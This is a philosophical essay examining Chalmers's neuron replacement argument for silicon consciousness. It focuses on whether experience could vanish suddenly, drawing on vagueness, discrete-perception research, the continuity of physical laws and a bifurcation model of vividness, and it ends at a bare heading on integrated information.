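# Could consciousness vanish suddenly? Thresholds, vagueness and the neuron replacement argument

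## What is supposed to happen between a conscious brain and its silicon copy?

The neuron replacement argument is a thought experiment in which a conscious person's neurons are replaced, one at a time, with silicon chips that do the same work. The question is what happens to the person's experience along the way. Several philosophers described such scenarios in the 1980s, but the best-known version comes from David Chalmers, who published it in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995) and again in *The Conscious Mind* (1996). He concludes that the finished silicon copy would be conscious. Otherwise, he reasons, experience would have to fade away or vanish abruptly somewhere among the intermediate cases, and he finds neither believable. He argues against fading at some length but gives abrupt vanishing about a paragraph. Whether abrupt vanishing deserves more attention depends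 on what sort of law could connect brains with experience, and on whether there must always be a fact about whether a system has any experience.

### Consciousness and functional organization

"Consciousness" here means phenomenal consciousness, or experience. A system is conscious in this sense if there is something it is like to be that system. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Phenomenal Consciousness, Defined and Defended as Innocently as I Can Manage*, thinks examples pick it out better than any analysis. Consider the swarm of colours you will probably see if you press the heels of your palms against your closed eyes for several seconds, the tune of "Happy Birthday" as you imagine it, the fear you feel after a near-accident on the road, and a dream. Compare them with the growth of your fingernails and your standing readiness to say "twenty-four" when someone asks for six times four.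 Consciousness is the obvious feature that the first four share and the last two lack. A dreamer is therefore conscious in this sense, although asleep. Philosophers call the felt qualities of experience, such as the look of red or the throb of a headache, "qualia", which explains Chalmers's title.

Schwitzgebel declines to define consciousness by its function, because people disagree about what function it has, if any. This is essential to the replacement argument. If "conscious" just meant "organized to perform certain functions", a working silicon copy would be conscious by definition, and the thought experiment would be unnecessary.

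The argument also needs the notion of functional organization, which is the pattern of causal dependence among a system's parts, inputs and outputs, whatever the parts are made of. According to Chalmers, you specify a functional organization by giving the number of components, the possible states of each, the rules by which each component's next state depends on the inputs and the earlier states of all the components, and the rules for the outputs. A brain realizes such a pattern, and a system of chips might in principle realize the same one.

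This requirement is hard for a system to meet. If a system has a billion parts with ten possible states each, the whole has 10 to the power of a billion possible states, and a reliable rule must fix which state follows each one. The right state happening to follow on one occasion is not enough. Chalmers uses this figure to answer the worry that a brain's organization might arise by chance in, say, the economy of Bolivia.

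Any system has functional organization at many levels. At a very coarse level, a brain is two interacting hemispheres, and a trivial device with two parts could share that organization without behaving like a person. Chalmers therefore requires a level fine enough to determine everything the system is disposed to do, and he uses the level of neurons as an example. He also requires the two systems to be in corresponding states, because your sleeping twin may have a brain wired like yours but does not share your experiences. Systems that match in both respects are functional isomorphs.

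According to Chalmers's principle of organizational invariance, functional isomorphs have the same experiences, whether their parts are neurons, chips, or beer cans and ping-pong balls. Many philosophers find this hard to believe. Ned Block pointed out that the population of China, suitably organized and equipped with radios, could mirror the workings of a brain, and he thought it bizarre to suppose that a group mind would result. Chalmers replies that it is just as hard to believe that a lump of grey matter produces experience, and yet it does. This seems a fair answer to Block's intuition, but it doesn't show that the population would be conscious. Chalmers devised his version of the replacement argument to settle the disagreement.

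### What the laws of nature allow

Chalmers accepts that a silicon isomorph without any experience is logically possible, but he denies that the laws of our world permit one. Something is logically possible if its description contains no contradiction, and naturally possible if the laws of nature allow it. For example, it is logically possible but naturally impossible for a plate released in a vacuum near a planet's surface to fly upward. Being able to imagine an unconscious copy is therefore no objection to Chalmers, because his claim is about natural possibility.

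The same standard applies to the ways experience might end. Chalmers needs only to show that an abrupt end is a poor guess about how nature works. He does not try to show that it is inconceivable. Chalmers thinks consciousness is nonphysical, but the argument does not depend on that. His principle requires a dependable link between organization and experience, which both physicalists and dualists can accept.

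The principle is also conditional. Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, observes that it is compatible with there being no possible silicon isomorphs of a human brain. Perhaps neurons do something that no chip could duplicate. The principle would then still be true of whatever isomorphs there are, but it would not apply to silicon. Objections about the engineering therefore don't weaken the case for the principle unless they show that gradual replacement is impossible for every pair of isomorphs.

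### The replacement series

Mogensen calls the original person Dave (Chalmers writes "me"). Dave is at a basketball game. Fans are shouting, the players' uniforms are bright red and yellow, the air smells of junk food, and he has a throbbing headache. At the other end of the series is Robot, a functional isomorph of Dave built entirely from chips. Robot takes in the same sights and sounds and behaves the same way. We suppose, for the sake of argument, that Robot experiences nothing because silicon is the wrong material.

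In the first system after Dave, one chip replaces one neuron. Tiny converters turn the incoming electrical and chemical signals into digital ones, and turn the chip's output back into signals that the neighbouring neurons can use. It doesn't matter how the chip computes its output. It can simulate the inside of a neuron or look up the right output in a table. In the next system, a second chip replaces an adjacent neuron, and the two chips connect directly, without converters between them. Later systems have larger and larger blocks of silicon, with converters only where chips meet living cells. If glial cells, the brain's other main type of cell, turn out to play a part in the processing, chips replace them as well. In the last system, no biological tissue does any of the processing.

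Every system in the series has the same functional organization as Dave, so each behaves as he does. Each cheers when Dave cheers and complains of a headache when he does. Joe, who is near the middle of the series with about half his neurons replaced, remarks on the vivid uniforms exactly as Dave does.

Chalmers's argument compares the experiences of neighbouring systems in a row, where each system differs from the next by one neuron. The systems need not be stages in a single patient's surgery, although that is the easiest way to picture them.

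1. Suppose that Robot, a functional isomorph of Dave, has no experience.
2. Dave has rich experience. So, somewhere between Dave and Robot, experience either fades or disappears suddenly.
3. It is not credible that experience fades while functional organization stays the same.
4. It is not credible that experience disappears suddenly.
5. So the supposition is wrong, and Robot has experience.

A shorter version of the argument is common. *Fading qualia and dancing qualia* (Speaks 2018), a set of course notes, gives it two premises: if isomorphs without experience are possible, then so is fading, and fading is not possible. Chalmers sums up the argument in much the same way, but this version leaves out a step. An unconscious Robot implies fading only if sudden disappearance has already been ruled out. The whole argument therefore depends on the brief dismissal of sudden disappearance in premise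 4, however strong the case against fading may be.

Chalmers does not present any of this as proof. He compares it to Schrödinger's cat, which settled nothing about quantum mechanics but raised a difficulty for every interpretation. A critic can accept that consciousness would fade or suddenly disappear, and still hold that Robot is unconscious, but Chalmers argues that this position is harder to accept than the critic may have expected.

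The argument also doesn't establish the whole principle of organizational invariance. It would show that Robot has some experience, but Robot might still see blue where Dave sees red. Chalmers has a second argument to exclude this, in which a switch flips part of a brain between neurons and chips and the subject's colours "dance" without the subject noticing. He once thought this second argument was the stronger one, even for showing that Robot has experience, but according to Mogensen he has since changed his mind and now relies more on the fading argument.

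### Why Chalmers thinks experience would not fade

If experience fades, Joe sees pale pink where Dave sees bright red. He hears the roar of the crowd as a distant rumble and feels his headache as a faint twinge. Yet he sincerely describes vivid colours and a terrible noise, and he reasons as well as Dave does. He would be a rational, conscious person who is wrong about nearly everything he is experiencing and has no way to find out. In familiar cases of fading, such as falling asleep, a person's functioning declines along with the experience, but Joe's does not.

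Chalmers's critics have tried to make Joe's condition seem less strange. The philosopher John Searle imagined a patient who knows that his sight is going and hears his own voice report a red object against his will. Chalmers answers that this patient would need new beliefs and new feelings of amazement, and that nothing in the processing has changed that could amount to either. This seems right, unless beliefs can change while the brain's processing stays the same. A harder case is blindness denial, in which people who cannot see insist that they can. Chalmers says that such patients have impaired reasoning and Joe does not. Block objects, in a passage Mogensen discusses, that this begs the question. If Joe's experience has faded, then his introspection is badly wrong, and that looks like a pathology whether or not his functional organization matches Dave's. Premise 3 is therefore plausible,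 but a determined opponent can resist it.

### Large steps, degrees and borderline cases

Words like "gradual" and "sudden" blur three questions about how experience might end, and answering one does not settle the others. Would experience end in one large step? Does it come in degrees? Can it be indeterminate whether a system has any experience?

Sudden disappearance, in Chalmers's sense, is a very large step, in which one system experiences the whole basketball game and its neighbour experiences nothing. But experience can also end at an exact point through a small step. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Borderline consciousness*, describes a visual field that shrinks to a tiny grey dot in the centre, which then disappears. There is a precise last moment of experience, though hardly anything is lost at it. He compares the dot to a single penny, because owning one is discretely different from owning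 nothing, even if it makes almost no difference to what you can buy.

The shrinking visual field also shows that something can vary by degrees and still have a sharp end. Jonathan Simon, in *Vagueness and Zombies*, compares consciousness to a light, which may be brighter or dimmer but is on if it gives any light at all. Someone who accepts the comparison can agree that experience varies in intensity and still insist that any system, at any moment, either has some experience or has none. Some philosophers have claimed that it makes no sense to call one creature "more conscious" than another, though Lee and Mankowitz, in *The Gradability of 'Conscious'*, have recently argued that it does.

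Indeterminacy is different again, and the standard illustration is baldness. *Vagueness* (Varzi 2003) gives the examples of Picasso, who was clearly bald, and the Count of Monte Cristo, who clearly was not. Between them are borderline cases, men with thinning hair of whom it is neither determinately true nor determinately false that they are bald. A property is vague if it can have borderline cases, and sharp if it cannot. Being bald is therefore vague, whereas being exactly equal to four is sharp, because a number even slightly different from four is not four.

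A borderline case in this sense raises a question that no possible inquiry could settle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Vagueness* distinguishes such questions from those that a better test would answer. A closer look may settle whether a man across the street is bald, but if he is truly borderline, you could count every hair on his head and still not know. The number of hairs is the graded basis of baldness, an underlying quantity that changes by small steps. We can know this number exactly and still not find a point where baldness begins.

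A borderline case of consciousness would be a system for which it is neither determinately true nor determinately false that there is anything it is like to be that system. This is easy to confuse with faint or hazy experience, which is still experience. As Schwitzgebel notes, you can imagine a speckled hen without imagining any definite number of speckles, but it is definitely like something to imagine the hen. It may be unclear whether a sensation is a pain or a tickle, but it is a sensation either way. Joe's tepid pink, if he has it, is also an experience.

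Premise 2 offers a choice between fading and sudden disappearance, but a series of systems whose middle members are borderline cases of consciousness doesn't obviously fit either. As Mogensen points out, Chalmers has the intuition that there can be no indeterminate cases of consciousness. To anyone who shares that intuition, the two options do seem to be the only ones.

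## Why does Chalmers reject a sudden cut-off, and are his reasons good?

In his 1996 book, Chalmers writes that sudden disappearance is not difficult to rule out, and he gives four objections to it. If experience could end at a single step in the replacement series, replacing one neuron could wipe out an entire field of experience. The laws of nature would contain "brute discontinuities" unlike any we know of. Any particular point for the disappearance, such as 50 or 25 per cent neural, would be arbitrary. And because we could replace the insides of a neuron in still smaller steps, whether there was any experience would ultimately depend on a few molecules. In his 1995 paper, Chalmers raises much the same objections and adds that an experimenter could make experience blink on and off at will by swapping a neuron and its chip back and forth.

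### One neuron, or a few molecules

Chalmers objects that a change as small as replacing one neuron should not make consciousness vanish. He also considers a different series, which runs from a person to a giant look-up table that merely produces the same behaviour. He concedes that sudden disappearance would be less implausible if neighbouring systems in such a series differed greatly.

The decisive neuron, though, would matter only because of the neurons replaced before it, so it wouldn't carry the whole field of experience by itself. A human brain has about a hundred billion neurons, so if the cut-off lies halfway along the series, the surgeon has already replaced fifty billion. If the surgeon had worked in a different order, replacing that neuron might have made no difference. In the same way, one vote can decide an election without counting for more than any other vote. Elections aren't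 mysterious, because people wrote a rule that defines a majority. Chalmers can fairly ask what plays the part of that rule in nature, but this is a question about laws, and we can't settle it either way by pointing out that neurons are small.

A critic might say that a neuron is large and complicated, so replacing one is not a small change. Chalmers replies that we can replace it a few molecules at a time. If no such step makes the whole field of experience vanish, then experience must fade while that one neuron is being replaced, and his argument against fading applies. This assumes that a cell can keep doing its job while it is partly a chip, which may be hard to arrange. Even if it can, the smaller steps add little to his argument, because someone who can accept that replacing one neuron in a hundred billion ends consciousness has little reason to deny that replacing a few molecules could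 do so.

Aides's *Yet Another Objection to Fading and Dancing Qualia*, a short paper on the online philosophy archive PhilArchive, describes a delicate vase hanging from a rope that is cut one fibre, or even one molecule, at a time. At some point the rope fails and the vase smashes. The example is a good answer to the claim that tiny causes cannot have large effects. But the last cut makes the rope fail because the remaining fibres cannot bear the load, whereas swapping a neuron for its chip changes nothing in how the parts of the brain affect one another. If experience vanished at that swap, no mechanism in the brain's functional organization would account for the loss, so any explanation would have to come from the material itself.

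### Experience that blinks on and off

Suppose the cut-off lies between two systems near the middle of the series, and an experimenter fits a switch that puts either the neuron or its replacement chip in control. With the neuron connected, the subject consciously sees and hears a basketball game. With the chip connected, he experiences nothing, although he goes on cheering. After the experimenter switches back to the neuron, the subject will say that he has enjoyed the game without a break.

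This is odd mainly because nobody notices the gaps. The switch itself adds less than it seems to, since any system that can cross a threshold in one direction can presumably cross it in the other. Mogensen replies that ordinary experience may already have such gaps. He thinks it is worth taking seriously the hypothesis that consciousness normally consists of discrete frames with nothing in between. We should expect not to notice the gaps, because during a gap no one is there to register it.

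The neuroscientist Rufin VanRullen explains how such frames would work in *Perceptual Cycles* (2016). Brain activity rises and falls in rhythms, and perception may be better at one phase than at the opposite phase. Discrete perception is a more extreme possibility, in which the brain sorts events into separate snapshots. An event that arrives too late for one snapshot goes into the next, so it is delayed but not lost. Two quick flashes might look simultaneous if they fall into the same snapshot, and successive if they fall into different ones.

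VanRullen combined ten experiments from his laboratory that used electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. In each experiment, the stimulus was the same on every trial but what people perceived varied. The phase of the brain's rhythms just before the stimulus helped predict what they perceived, most clearly for rhythms of about 7 and 11 cycles per second. Across the wider literature, phase accounted for only about 10 to 20 per cent of the variation between trials. VanRullen notes that noise in the measurements may hide a larger effect, but the effect found so far does not show that experience switches on and off.

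A more serious problem for Mogensen's use of this work is that VanRullen rejects the old idea that one central rhythm governs all perception. He thinks several rhythms coexist, perhaps one for sensory processing and a slower one for attention, and that they may run in different brain networks. If so, a gap in one network need not coincide with gaps in the others. The blinking scenario requires a moment when the sights, the sounds and the headache are all absent, and there might never be such a moment.

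Herzog, Drissi-Daoudi and Doerig (2020) argue for a different model in *All in Good Time*, in which long periods of continuous unconscious processing precede each discrete conscious percept. An experiment in *Sequential neural dynamics underlie unconscious integration and conscious perception of visual stimuli* (Menétrey, Herzog and Pascucci, 2026) supports this model. The researchers showed 18 people a vertical line followed by pairs of lines spreading outward. If the lower half of one line is shifted slightly to the left or right, people see the same shift in every line. If two lines have opposite shifts, people cannot report them separately. Even so, the researchers could use a computer to detect when each shift had occurred, from EEG activity at the back of the head about 200 milliseconds afterwards. A later pattern of activity, centred further forward, correlated with what people reported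 seeing. Earlier behavioural work had estimated that the brain combines the shifts over roughly 290 to 450 milliseconds.

This is good evidence that the brain registers details which never reach experience as separate events, but weaker evidence for gaps in experience. A percept might arrive late and all at once, then last until the next one replaces it, like a slide on a screen. Menétrey and colleagues warn that their recordings do not reveal exactly when conscious perception occurs, that the later pattern may partly reflect decision-making, and that their experiment cannot separate felt experience from the ability to report. The discrete model also has critics. Doerig, Scharnowski and Herzog (2019) defend it against one group of them in *Building perception block by block*, and the review *Consciousness Without Content* reports the objection that the same findings fit continuous models.

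Mogensen doesn't need the frames to be real, however. If scientists can sensibly ask whether experience has unnoticed gaps, then such gaps are not absurd, and Chalmers cannot treat them as absurd in the case of the switch. Frames would not make the single neuron less puzzling, because each gap in a normal brain would accompany some change in brain activity, and the switch leaves that activity unchanged. Perhaps this is why the book leaves out the point about blinking and keeps the other objections.

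### A break in the laws of nature

Chalmers's most substantial objection to a sudden cut-off is that it would be discontinuous. He says that in all known fundamental laws, a magnitude that depends on a continuous magnitude varies continuously with it. He adds that continuous dependencies cannot combine to produce a discontinuous one, and he gives the same reply to anyone who cites the sensitive systems studied in nonlinear dynamics.

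"Continuous" has its mathematical meaning here. A dependence is continuous if you can make the change in the output as small as you like by making the change in the input small enough. Let q be the fraction of the brain that is silicon, and let r be the richness of experience, from 1 for Dave down to 0 for Robot. Here are three possible laws:

- r = 1 − q. Experience declines steadily and runs out only when the brain is all silicon.
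- r = 1 − q/0.6 until q reaches 0.6, and r = 0 from then on. Experience ends at an exact point, but there is almost nothing left to lose when it does.
- r = 1 while q is below 0.6, and r = 0 from then on. Experience stays rich until it vanishes.

Only the last of these, sudden disappearance, is discontinuous. Chalmers's complaint is about the size of the drop.

Neurons and molecules come in whole numbers, so a replacement series never passes through every value of q. One could quibble that there is then no discontinuity, because there is no continuous magnitude for experience to depend on. Chalmers's objection still holds in a looser form, because fundamental laws, as far as we know, do not make very large differences depend on arbitrarily small ones.

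Aides offers the photoelectric effect as a counterexample. Light can knock electrons out of a metal only if its frequency is above a certain threshold. Frequency varies continuously, but an electron either leaves the metal or stays. This is a real threshold in nature, but it resembles the second law in the list more than the third. The greatest energy with which an electron can leave is hf − W, where f is the frequency of the light, h is a constant and W is the energy needed to free the electron. This energy is zero at the threshold, where hf equals W, and grows smoothly as the frequency rises above it.

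Quantum jumps look like a better precedent. An atom can pass from one energy level to another, and a measurement of its energy never finds a value between the two. Yet according to the standard equation of quantum mechanics, the atom's state changes smoothly until someone measures it. Physicists disagree about whether measurement makes the state collapse abruptly. If it does, Chalmers's "unlike those we find anywhere else" is too strong. But even then, a tiny change in the state before measurement makes only a tiny change in the probability of each outcome.

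A defender of sudden disappearance could copy this feature of quantum jumps. Suppose that every system in the series has either the full experience of the basketball game or none, and that the chance of full experience falls smoothly from 1 for Dave to 0 for Robot. Then the law would have no break, there would be no special percentage to explain, and no system would have a faded experience. A serious drawback is that two physically identical systems could differ completely in experience, while both Chalmers and most of his opponents assume that experience depends systematically on the physical facts. Since there is no other reason to accept such a law, quantum jumps offer a model for sudden disappearance but little support for it.

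#### Does the complaint assume dualism?

Chalmers naturally speaks of discontinuities in fundamental laws, because as a dualist he thinks that basic laws of nature connect physical processes in the brain with experience, much as other basic laws connect mass and gravity. If experience disappeared suddenly, one of these laws would have to contain the break, since nothing more basic would explain it.

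Many physicalists don't believe in such laws. On one view, an experience simply is a certain pattern of brain activity, as water is liquid H2O. No law of nature produces water from liquid H2O, because they are the same thing, and likewise no law would produce Dave's experience from the pattern of activity in his brain. Once enough of his neurons have been replaced with silicon, the pattern is no longer a pattern of brain activity and the experience is over, but this involves no discontinuity in a fundamental law. Mogensen defends sudden disappearance on these grounds, for the case in which terms like "brain activity" have exact but hidden cut-offs. He argues that if one neuron can determine whether something is a brain, we need not be embarrassed to say that vivid experience ends at that point.

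An endnote in Chalmers's book suggests how he would answer the physicalist. He considers the view that consciousness is necessarily biological, and argues that neurons have no more of a conceptual link to experience than silicon does. He therefore thinks the view is probably best understood as a kind of dualism, and that otherwise its defenders must appeal to a brute necessity connecting biochemistry with consciousness. If he is right, the break returns, either in a law or in a brute necessity. But then his charge of brute discontinuity depends on his wider case against physicalism, even though his principle of organizational invariance may be neutral between physicalism and dualism.

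The identity theorist still has to explain how such a small physical change could end a rich experience. If there is an exact number of hairs at which a man becomes bald, a man who crosses it loses only one hair and now counts as bald, whereas Dave's counterpart at the cut-off stops experiencing the crowd, the colours and the headache. Mogensen answers with an analogy. If you write a sentence about someone's bright yellow socks over and over, pressing more lightly with the pencil each time, the writing gets fainter, but it still describes the socks as bright yellow until it disappears. Experience might likewise stay vivid to the end while the brain activity that carries it gradually degrades.

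The analogy shows that a content can end abruptly even though what carries it changes gradually. Whether it removes the sense of a great loss is less clear. Nothing yellow was ever on the page, so nothing yellow vanishes with the last sentence, whereas Dave's colours seem to be present in his experience and not merely described. People who think that the felt character of experience consists in what it represents will not be persuaded by this objection. According to Mogensen, Chalmers himself has identified the two, so he is not well placed to raise it.

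Dualists have a different reason for doubt. Aides notes that, on Chalmers's own view, the facts of physics alone would give us no compelling reason to believe in experience. It is then unclear why we should expect the laws of experience to follow the pattern of physical laws. Every fundamental law we know is continuous, which is surely some evidence that a law of experience would be continuous too. But all the known laws connect one physical magnitude with another, and a law connecting matter with experience would be of a very different kind.

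### Is an unexplained threshold an arbitrary one?

When Chalmers asks "50 percent neural? 25 percent?", he implies that no answer would be better than another. This might be true in two ways. A threshold might be unprincipled, meaning that nothing in nature distinguishes it from neighbouring values, like a border someone drew with a ruler. Or it might only be unexplained, meaning that nobody can say why it has the value it has.

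A cut-off at some percentage of neurons does look arbitrary. Fifty per cent of a brain could be one whole hemisphere or every other cell throughout, and it would be strange if experience depended on the total and not on which cells had gone. This is a reason to look for a better quantity than the percentage, but it doesn't show that no quantity could have a natural threshold.

An unexplained value is much easier to accept. The fine-structure constant, which measures the strength of the electromagnetic force, is about 1/137, and no accepted theory explains why. Physicists would like an explanation, but they do not reject electromagnetism because they lack one. Chalmers in particular cannot object to a law just because it is unexplained, since he believes in basic laws connecting the physical with experience. He remarks elsewhere in the book that such a connection is no more miraculous than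 any other contingent law.

Unlike the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of a smooth relation, a threshold would mark a break in one. Physicists can also measure the constant, because it affects the light that atoms emit, among other things. No outside observer could find the threshold by testing the systems in the replacement series, since they all behave alike. Believing in a threshold therefore means accepting a number that we could neither explain nor discover in this way. This is a drawback, but any denial of organizational invariance shares it, since anyone who says that Robot is unconscious already believes in a difference that no behavioural test can reveal.

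Chalmers's complaint also applies to each point individually. With a hundred billion neurons, the cut-off is very unlikely to fall at any given one. This does not show that a cut-off is unlikely to exist, just as the long odds against each lottery ticket do not show that no ticket will win.

The complaint about arbitrariness also applies to gradual fading. If experience faded to nothing at 60 per cent silicon, as in the second law above, we could ask why it was 60 and not 59. Only a fade that ended exactly at the last neuron would avoid this question. Chalmers does not need to raise the complaint against fading, because he has other grounds for rejecting it. But if arbitrariness counts equally against both options, it gives no special reason to reject sudden disappearance.

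### Why there is no mistaken subject

Chalmers's main objection to fading, that Joe would be massively wrong about his own experience, does not apply to sudden disappearance. Every system before the cut-off has experience as rich as Dave's, so its reports of bright red uniforms and a throbbing headache are correct. After the cut-off there is no experience, and so no subject whose experience the reports could misdescribe. Chalmers accepts this about Robot, writing that if it has no experience, "in a sense there is nobody in there to be wrong".

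Aides objects that Chalmers makes fading look bad by contrasting it with total darkness, in which false reports are tolerable. But total darkness would also follow if consciousness disappeared suddenly. Aides concludes that if the argument from error doesn't apply there, and the complaints about discontinuity aren't enough by themselves, the thought experiment is unconvincing.

One might extend the charge of error to the last conscious system before the cut-off. Its reports are true, but it would have made the same reports with one more neuron replaced and no experience at all, so its accuracy looks like luck. This is a fair worry about how anyone could know that they are conscious if experience can vanish without affecting what they say. But the worry applies to Dave as well, once we suppose that he could have an unconscious isomorph such as Robot, so it would remain even if experience faded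 gradually between the two.

The switch is a partial exception. After the experimenter restores the neuron, the subject is conscious again and seems to remember several minutes of the game that he never experienced. He is a rational, conscious person with a false belief about his past experience, though he is right about what he is experiencing now. Chalmers's principle that conscious beings can generally judge their experience accurately draws its support from our grasp of present experience. Memory is less reliable, and if experience comes in frames, we all make a small mistake of the same sort whenever we take our past experience to have been unbroken.

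### How much weight the dismissal bears

The charge of error does not apply to the sudden option, so Chalmers has only the four complaints against it, which make it seem improbable but don't rule it out. The strength of his case depends on how improbable it is compared with the conclusion he wants us to accept.

If we set borderline cases aside and grant that Chalmers's case against fading succeeds completely, either experience disappears suddenly or Robot is conscious. How confident you should then be that Robot is conscious depends on how likely you originally thought that was compared with a sudden disappearance. If you thought it fifty times as likely, you should now be about 98 per cent confident. If you gave each possibility one chance in a hundred, you should now be undecided.

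A dualist with no firm opinion about silicon has some reason to agree with Chalmers, because a large break in a basic law would be surprising. Someone who identifies experience with activity in living tissue has much less reason to agree, and people who hold that view are among the most likely to deny that Robot is conscious.

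## Could brain dynamics or structure fix a threshold that is not arbitrary?

Chalmers's complaints about arbitrary points and brute discontinuities would be much weaker if smooth laws could produce a sharp change in experience at a point those laws determine. Freezing is a model for this. Water at ordinary pressure turns to ice at 0°C and expands by about 9 per cent, yet no fundamental law has a break at that temperature. Liquid and solid each have a free energy, a quantity that combines energy with disorder, and water tends to settle into whichever state has less of it. Both free energies vary smoothly with temperature, and the threshold is at 0°C because the solid's free energy falls below the liquid's there as the water cools.

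The comparison with freezing answers the objection that a threshold would be arbitrary better than the objection that the change would be discontinuous. A glass of water freezes gradually, and for a while it holds both ice and liquid. Physicists derive a true discontinuity only by treating the number of molecules as infinite. For any finite number, the equilibrium properties change continuously with temperature, though over a range much too narrow to measure.

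Two proposals would give experience this general kind of threshold. One treats vivid experience as a state that can become unstable, and the other assigns experience to whichever system has the most of a certain quantity.

### A vivid state that stops being stable

Sebastián and Martínez (2024), in *Gradualism, bifurcation and fading qualia*, argue that philosophers are too quick to assume that abrupt changes need abrupt causes. They accept that a quantity governed by continuous equations never jumps from one instant to the next. But such a quantity often spends most of its time near a stable fixed point, and a tiny change in the underlying conditions can change which stable fixed points exist. They think Chalmers overlooks this in his argument.

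A fixed point is a value at which a quantity stays if nothing disturbs it. It is stable if the quantity returns to it after a small disturbance, as a marble returns to the bottom of a bowl. It is unstable if a small disturbance grows, as it does for a marble balanced on a dome. A bifurcation is a change in the number or stability of the fixed points as some condition varies. For example, if you slowly flatten the dip that holds a marble, the marble will eventually roll away, even though your last adjustment was no bigger than the others.

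Mogensen reports the equation that Sebastián and Martínez use:

dH/dt = LH + H³ − H⁵

Here H is the vividness of a person's experience, dH/dt is its rate of change, and L corresponds to the number of active neurons. To apply this to the replacement series, suppose that L is 0 for Dave and falls slightly each time a chip replaces a neuron. When L is negative, the first term reduces vividness. The second term increases vividness, and does so more strongly the more vivid the experience already is. The third stops vividness from growing without limit.

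The fixed points are the values of H that make the right-hand side zero. H = 0 is always one of them. The others satisfy L + H² − H⁴ = 0, so H² = (1 ± √(1 + 4L))/2, where the plus sign gives a stable, vivid state and the minus sign gives an unstable tipping point. H moves towards the vivid state if it starts above the tipping point and sinks towards zero if it starts below.

| L | Vivid state | Tipping point | Is H = 0 stable? |
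|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | No |
| −0.20 | 0.85 | 0.53 | Yes |
| −0.24 | 0.77 | 0.63 | Yes |
| −0.25 | 0.71 | 0.71 | Yes |
| Below −0.25 | None | None | Yes |

As L falls, the vivid state and the tipping point move closer together until they meet at L = −0.25. By then, vividness has dropped by less than a third. Below −0.25, the formula contains the square root of a negative number, so the vivid state no longer exists and H = 0 is the only fixed point left.

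The cut-off follows from the form of the equation, so it doesn't have to be added to the law separately. But its position depends on the equation's coefficients. If the last two terms were aH³ and bH⁵, the cut-off would be at −a²/4b. Whether the threshold is principled therefore depends on whether something about brains fixes a and b.

### Why replacing the last neuron would not bring experience back

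Zero is stable whenever L is below 0. Suppose a surgeon goes one neuron past the cut-off, and H sinks to zero. If she then puts that neuron back, a vivid state is possible again, but H stays at zero because zero remains stable until she restores every neuron and L returns to 0. Even then, something would have to nudge H upwards, because under this equation H never changes if it is exactly zero.

Physicists call this kind of dependence on the past hysteresis, and water shows it too. Very pure water can stay liquid when cooled to −10°C. Once it has frozen, warming it to −5°C does not melt it, although it was liquid at −5°C while it was cooling.

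In this case, Chalmers's experimenter could not make experience blink on and off by switching between one neuron and its chip. If he leaves the chip connected for long enough, experience ends and reconnecting the neuron does not restart it. If he switches back quickly, H does not have time to fall past the tipping point, and the subject's experience hardly changes. A system that crosses a threshold in one direction may not be able to cross back at the same point. The blinking scenario is therefore an objection to only some sharp thresholds.

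### How sudden is the fall?

Chalmers anticipated this kind of proposal in a footnote to his 1995 paper. He grants that in nonlinear dynamics, a small change in one magnitude can produce a large change in another. But the dependence is still continuous, he says, so the second magnitude will take intermediate values in intermediate cases, and the analogy leads back to fading. Mogensen makes a similar point about this equation. When the vivid state disappears, H still passes through the values between 0.71 and 0, and the equation doesn't determine whether this is fast or slow in any ordinary sense.

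We can at least work out how long the loss takes in the equation's own units of time. When L is just below the cut-off, the drain on vividness barely exceeds the growth, so H lingers near 0.71 before it drops. If L is a hundred times closer to the cut-off, H lingers ten times as long. If L falls from 0 to −1 as chips replace a hundred billion neurons, the first system past the cut-off would take at least half a million units to lose its vivid experience. H would stay near 0.71 for nearly all of that time, then fall from 0.63 to 0.10 in fewer than 20 units. If a unit is a millisecond, the subject waits more than eight minutes and then loses most of his remaining experience in about a fiftieth of a second. If a unit is an hour, the same drop takes most of a day.

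This matters because Chalmers's case against fading is about a lasting condition. Joe is wrong about his experience for the whole game, which is much stranger than being wrong about it for a fiftieth of a second. If each system in the series has long enough to settle, one has a vividness of 0.71, its neighbour has practically none, and no system settles into a faint experience. Chalmers is still right that vividness at any given moment after the replacement depends continuously on L. So if the systems settle fast enough, the bifurcation avoids most of what is objectionable about Joe without requiring a discontinuous law.

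The qualification "practically none" is needed because H never reaches zero in the equation. Near zero, it falls by a fixed proportion in each unit of time. Taken literally, the equation describes an experience that keeps getting fainter but never ends. A defender would have to add that there is no experience below some minimum value of H. That minimum would be a second threshold, though the step there would be very small.

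Mogensen considers whether consciousness could depend on stability itself, which changes abruptly. He points out that this cannot work for H, because any vividness above zero already implies some experience, whether or not its value is stable. He also notes that stability is arguably not a magnitude, so its abrupt changes are no exception to Chalmers's rule that magnitudes depend continuously on one another.

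His more basic complaint is that Sebastián and Martínez give no positive reason to think that vividness obeys such an equation, and say only that we should not assume it doesn't. Their point exposes a gap in Chalmers's reasoning, because settled states can change sharply without a brute discontinuity, but it doesn't give us a reason to believe that experience would end this way.

### What could the bifurcating variable be?

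Finding a suitable variable is harder than answering any of these objections. By stipulation, all the systems in the replacement series have the same functional organization. Corresponding components respond to their inputs in the same way, so signals spread equally far through the brain, and distant regions synchronize to the same extent. Any variable calculated from these facts has the same value and the same stability in Dave, Joe and Robot, so it cannot bifurcate anywhere along the series. Real brains may switch abruptly between conscious and unconscious states, but if their activity changes too, they offer no example of a variable that changes while activity stays the same.

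H would therefore have to depend on something that the chips fail to reproduce. One candidate is the electric field that neurons generate. If the field affects when neurons fire, it contributes to the brain's functional organization, and the chips must reproduce its effects. If it doesn't, each replacement presumably removes a small share of the field, so it would decline gradually. The equation needs a variable that builds on itself, as the H³ term does, without affecting how the neurons fire. Chemical reactions inside a cell can sustain themselves, but it is hard to see why replacing a neuron on the other side of the brain would disturb them. Mogensen also finds it unclear what the variable could be, and this seems to me the most serious objection to the proposal.

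A dualist could say that H is experience itself and that the equation is a basic law of nature, rather than look for a physical variable. Such a law would be smooth, so Chalmers could not accuse it of brute discontinuity. But it would make experience depend on the brain's past as well as its present state. The surgeon could make two brains with neurons and chips in all the same places and L equal to −0.20, one by replacing some of Dave's neurons and the other by giving neurons back to Robot. The brain that began as Dave's would have a vividness of 0.85, and the one that began as Robot's would have no experience, even if they were now physically identical. A law modelled on quantum jumps has the same drawback, which neither Chalmers nor most of his opponents would accept.

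### Integrated information and the largest value

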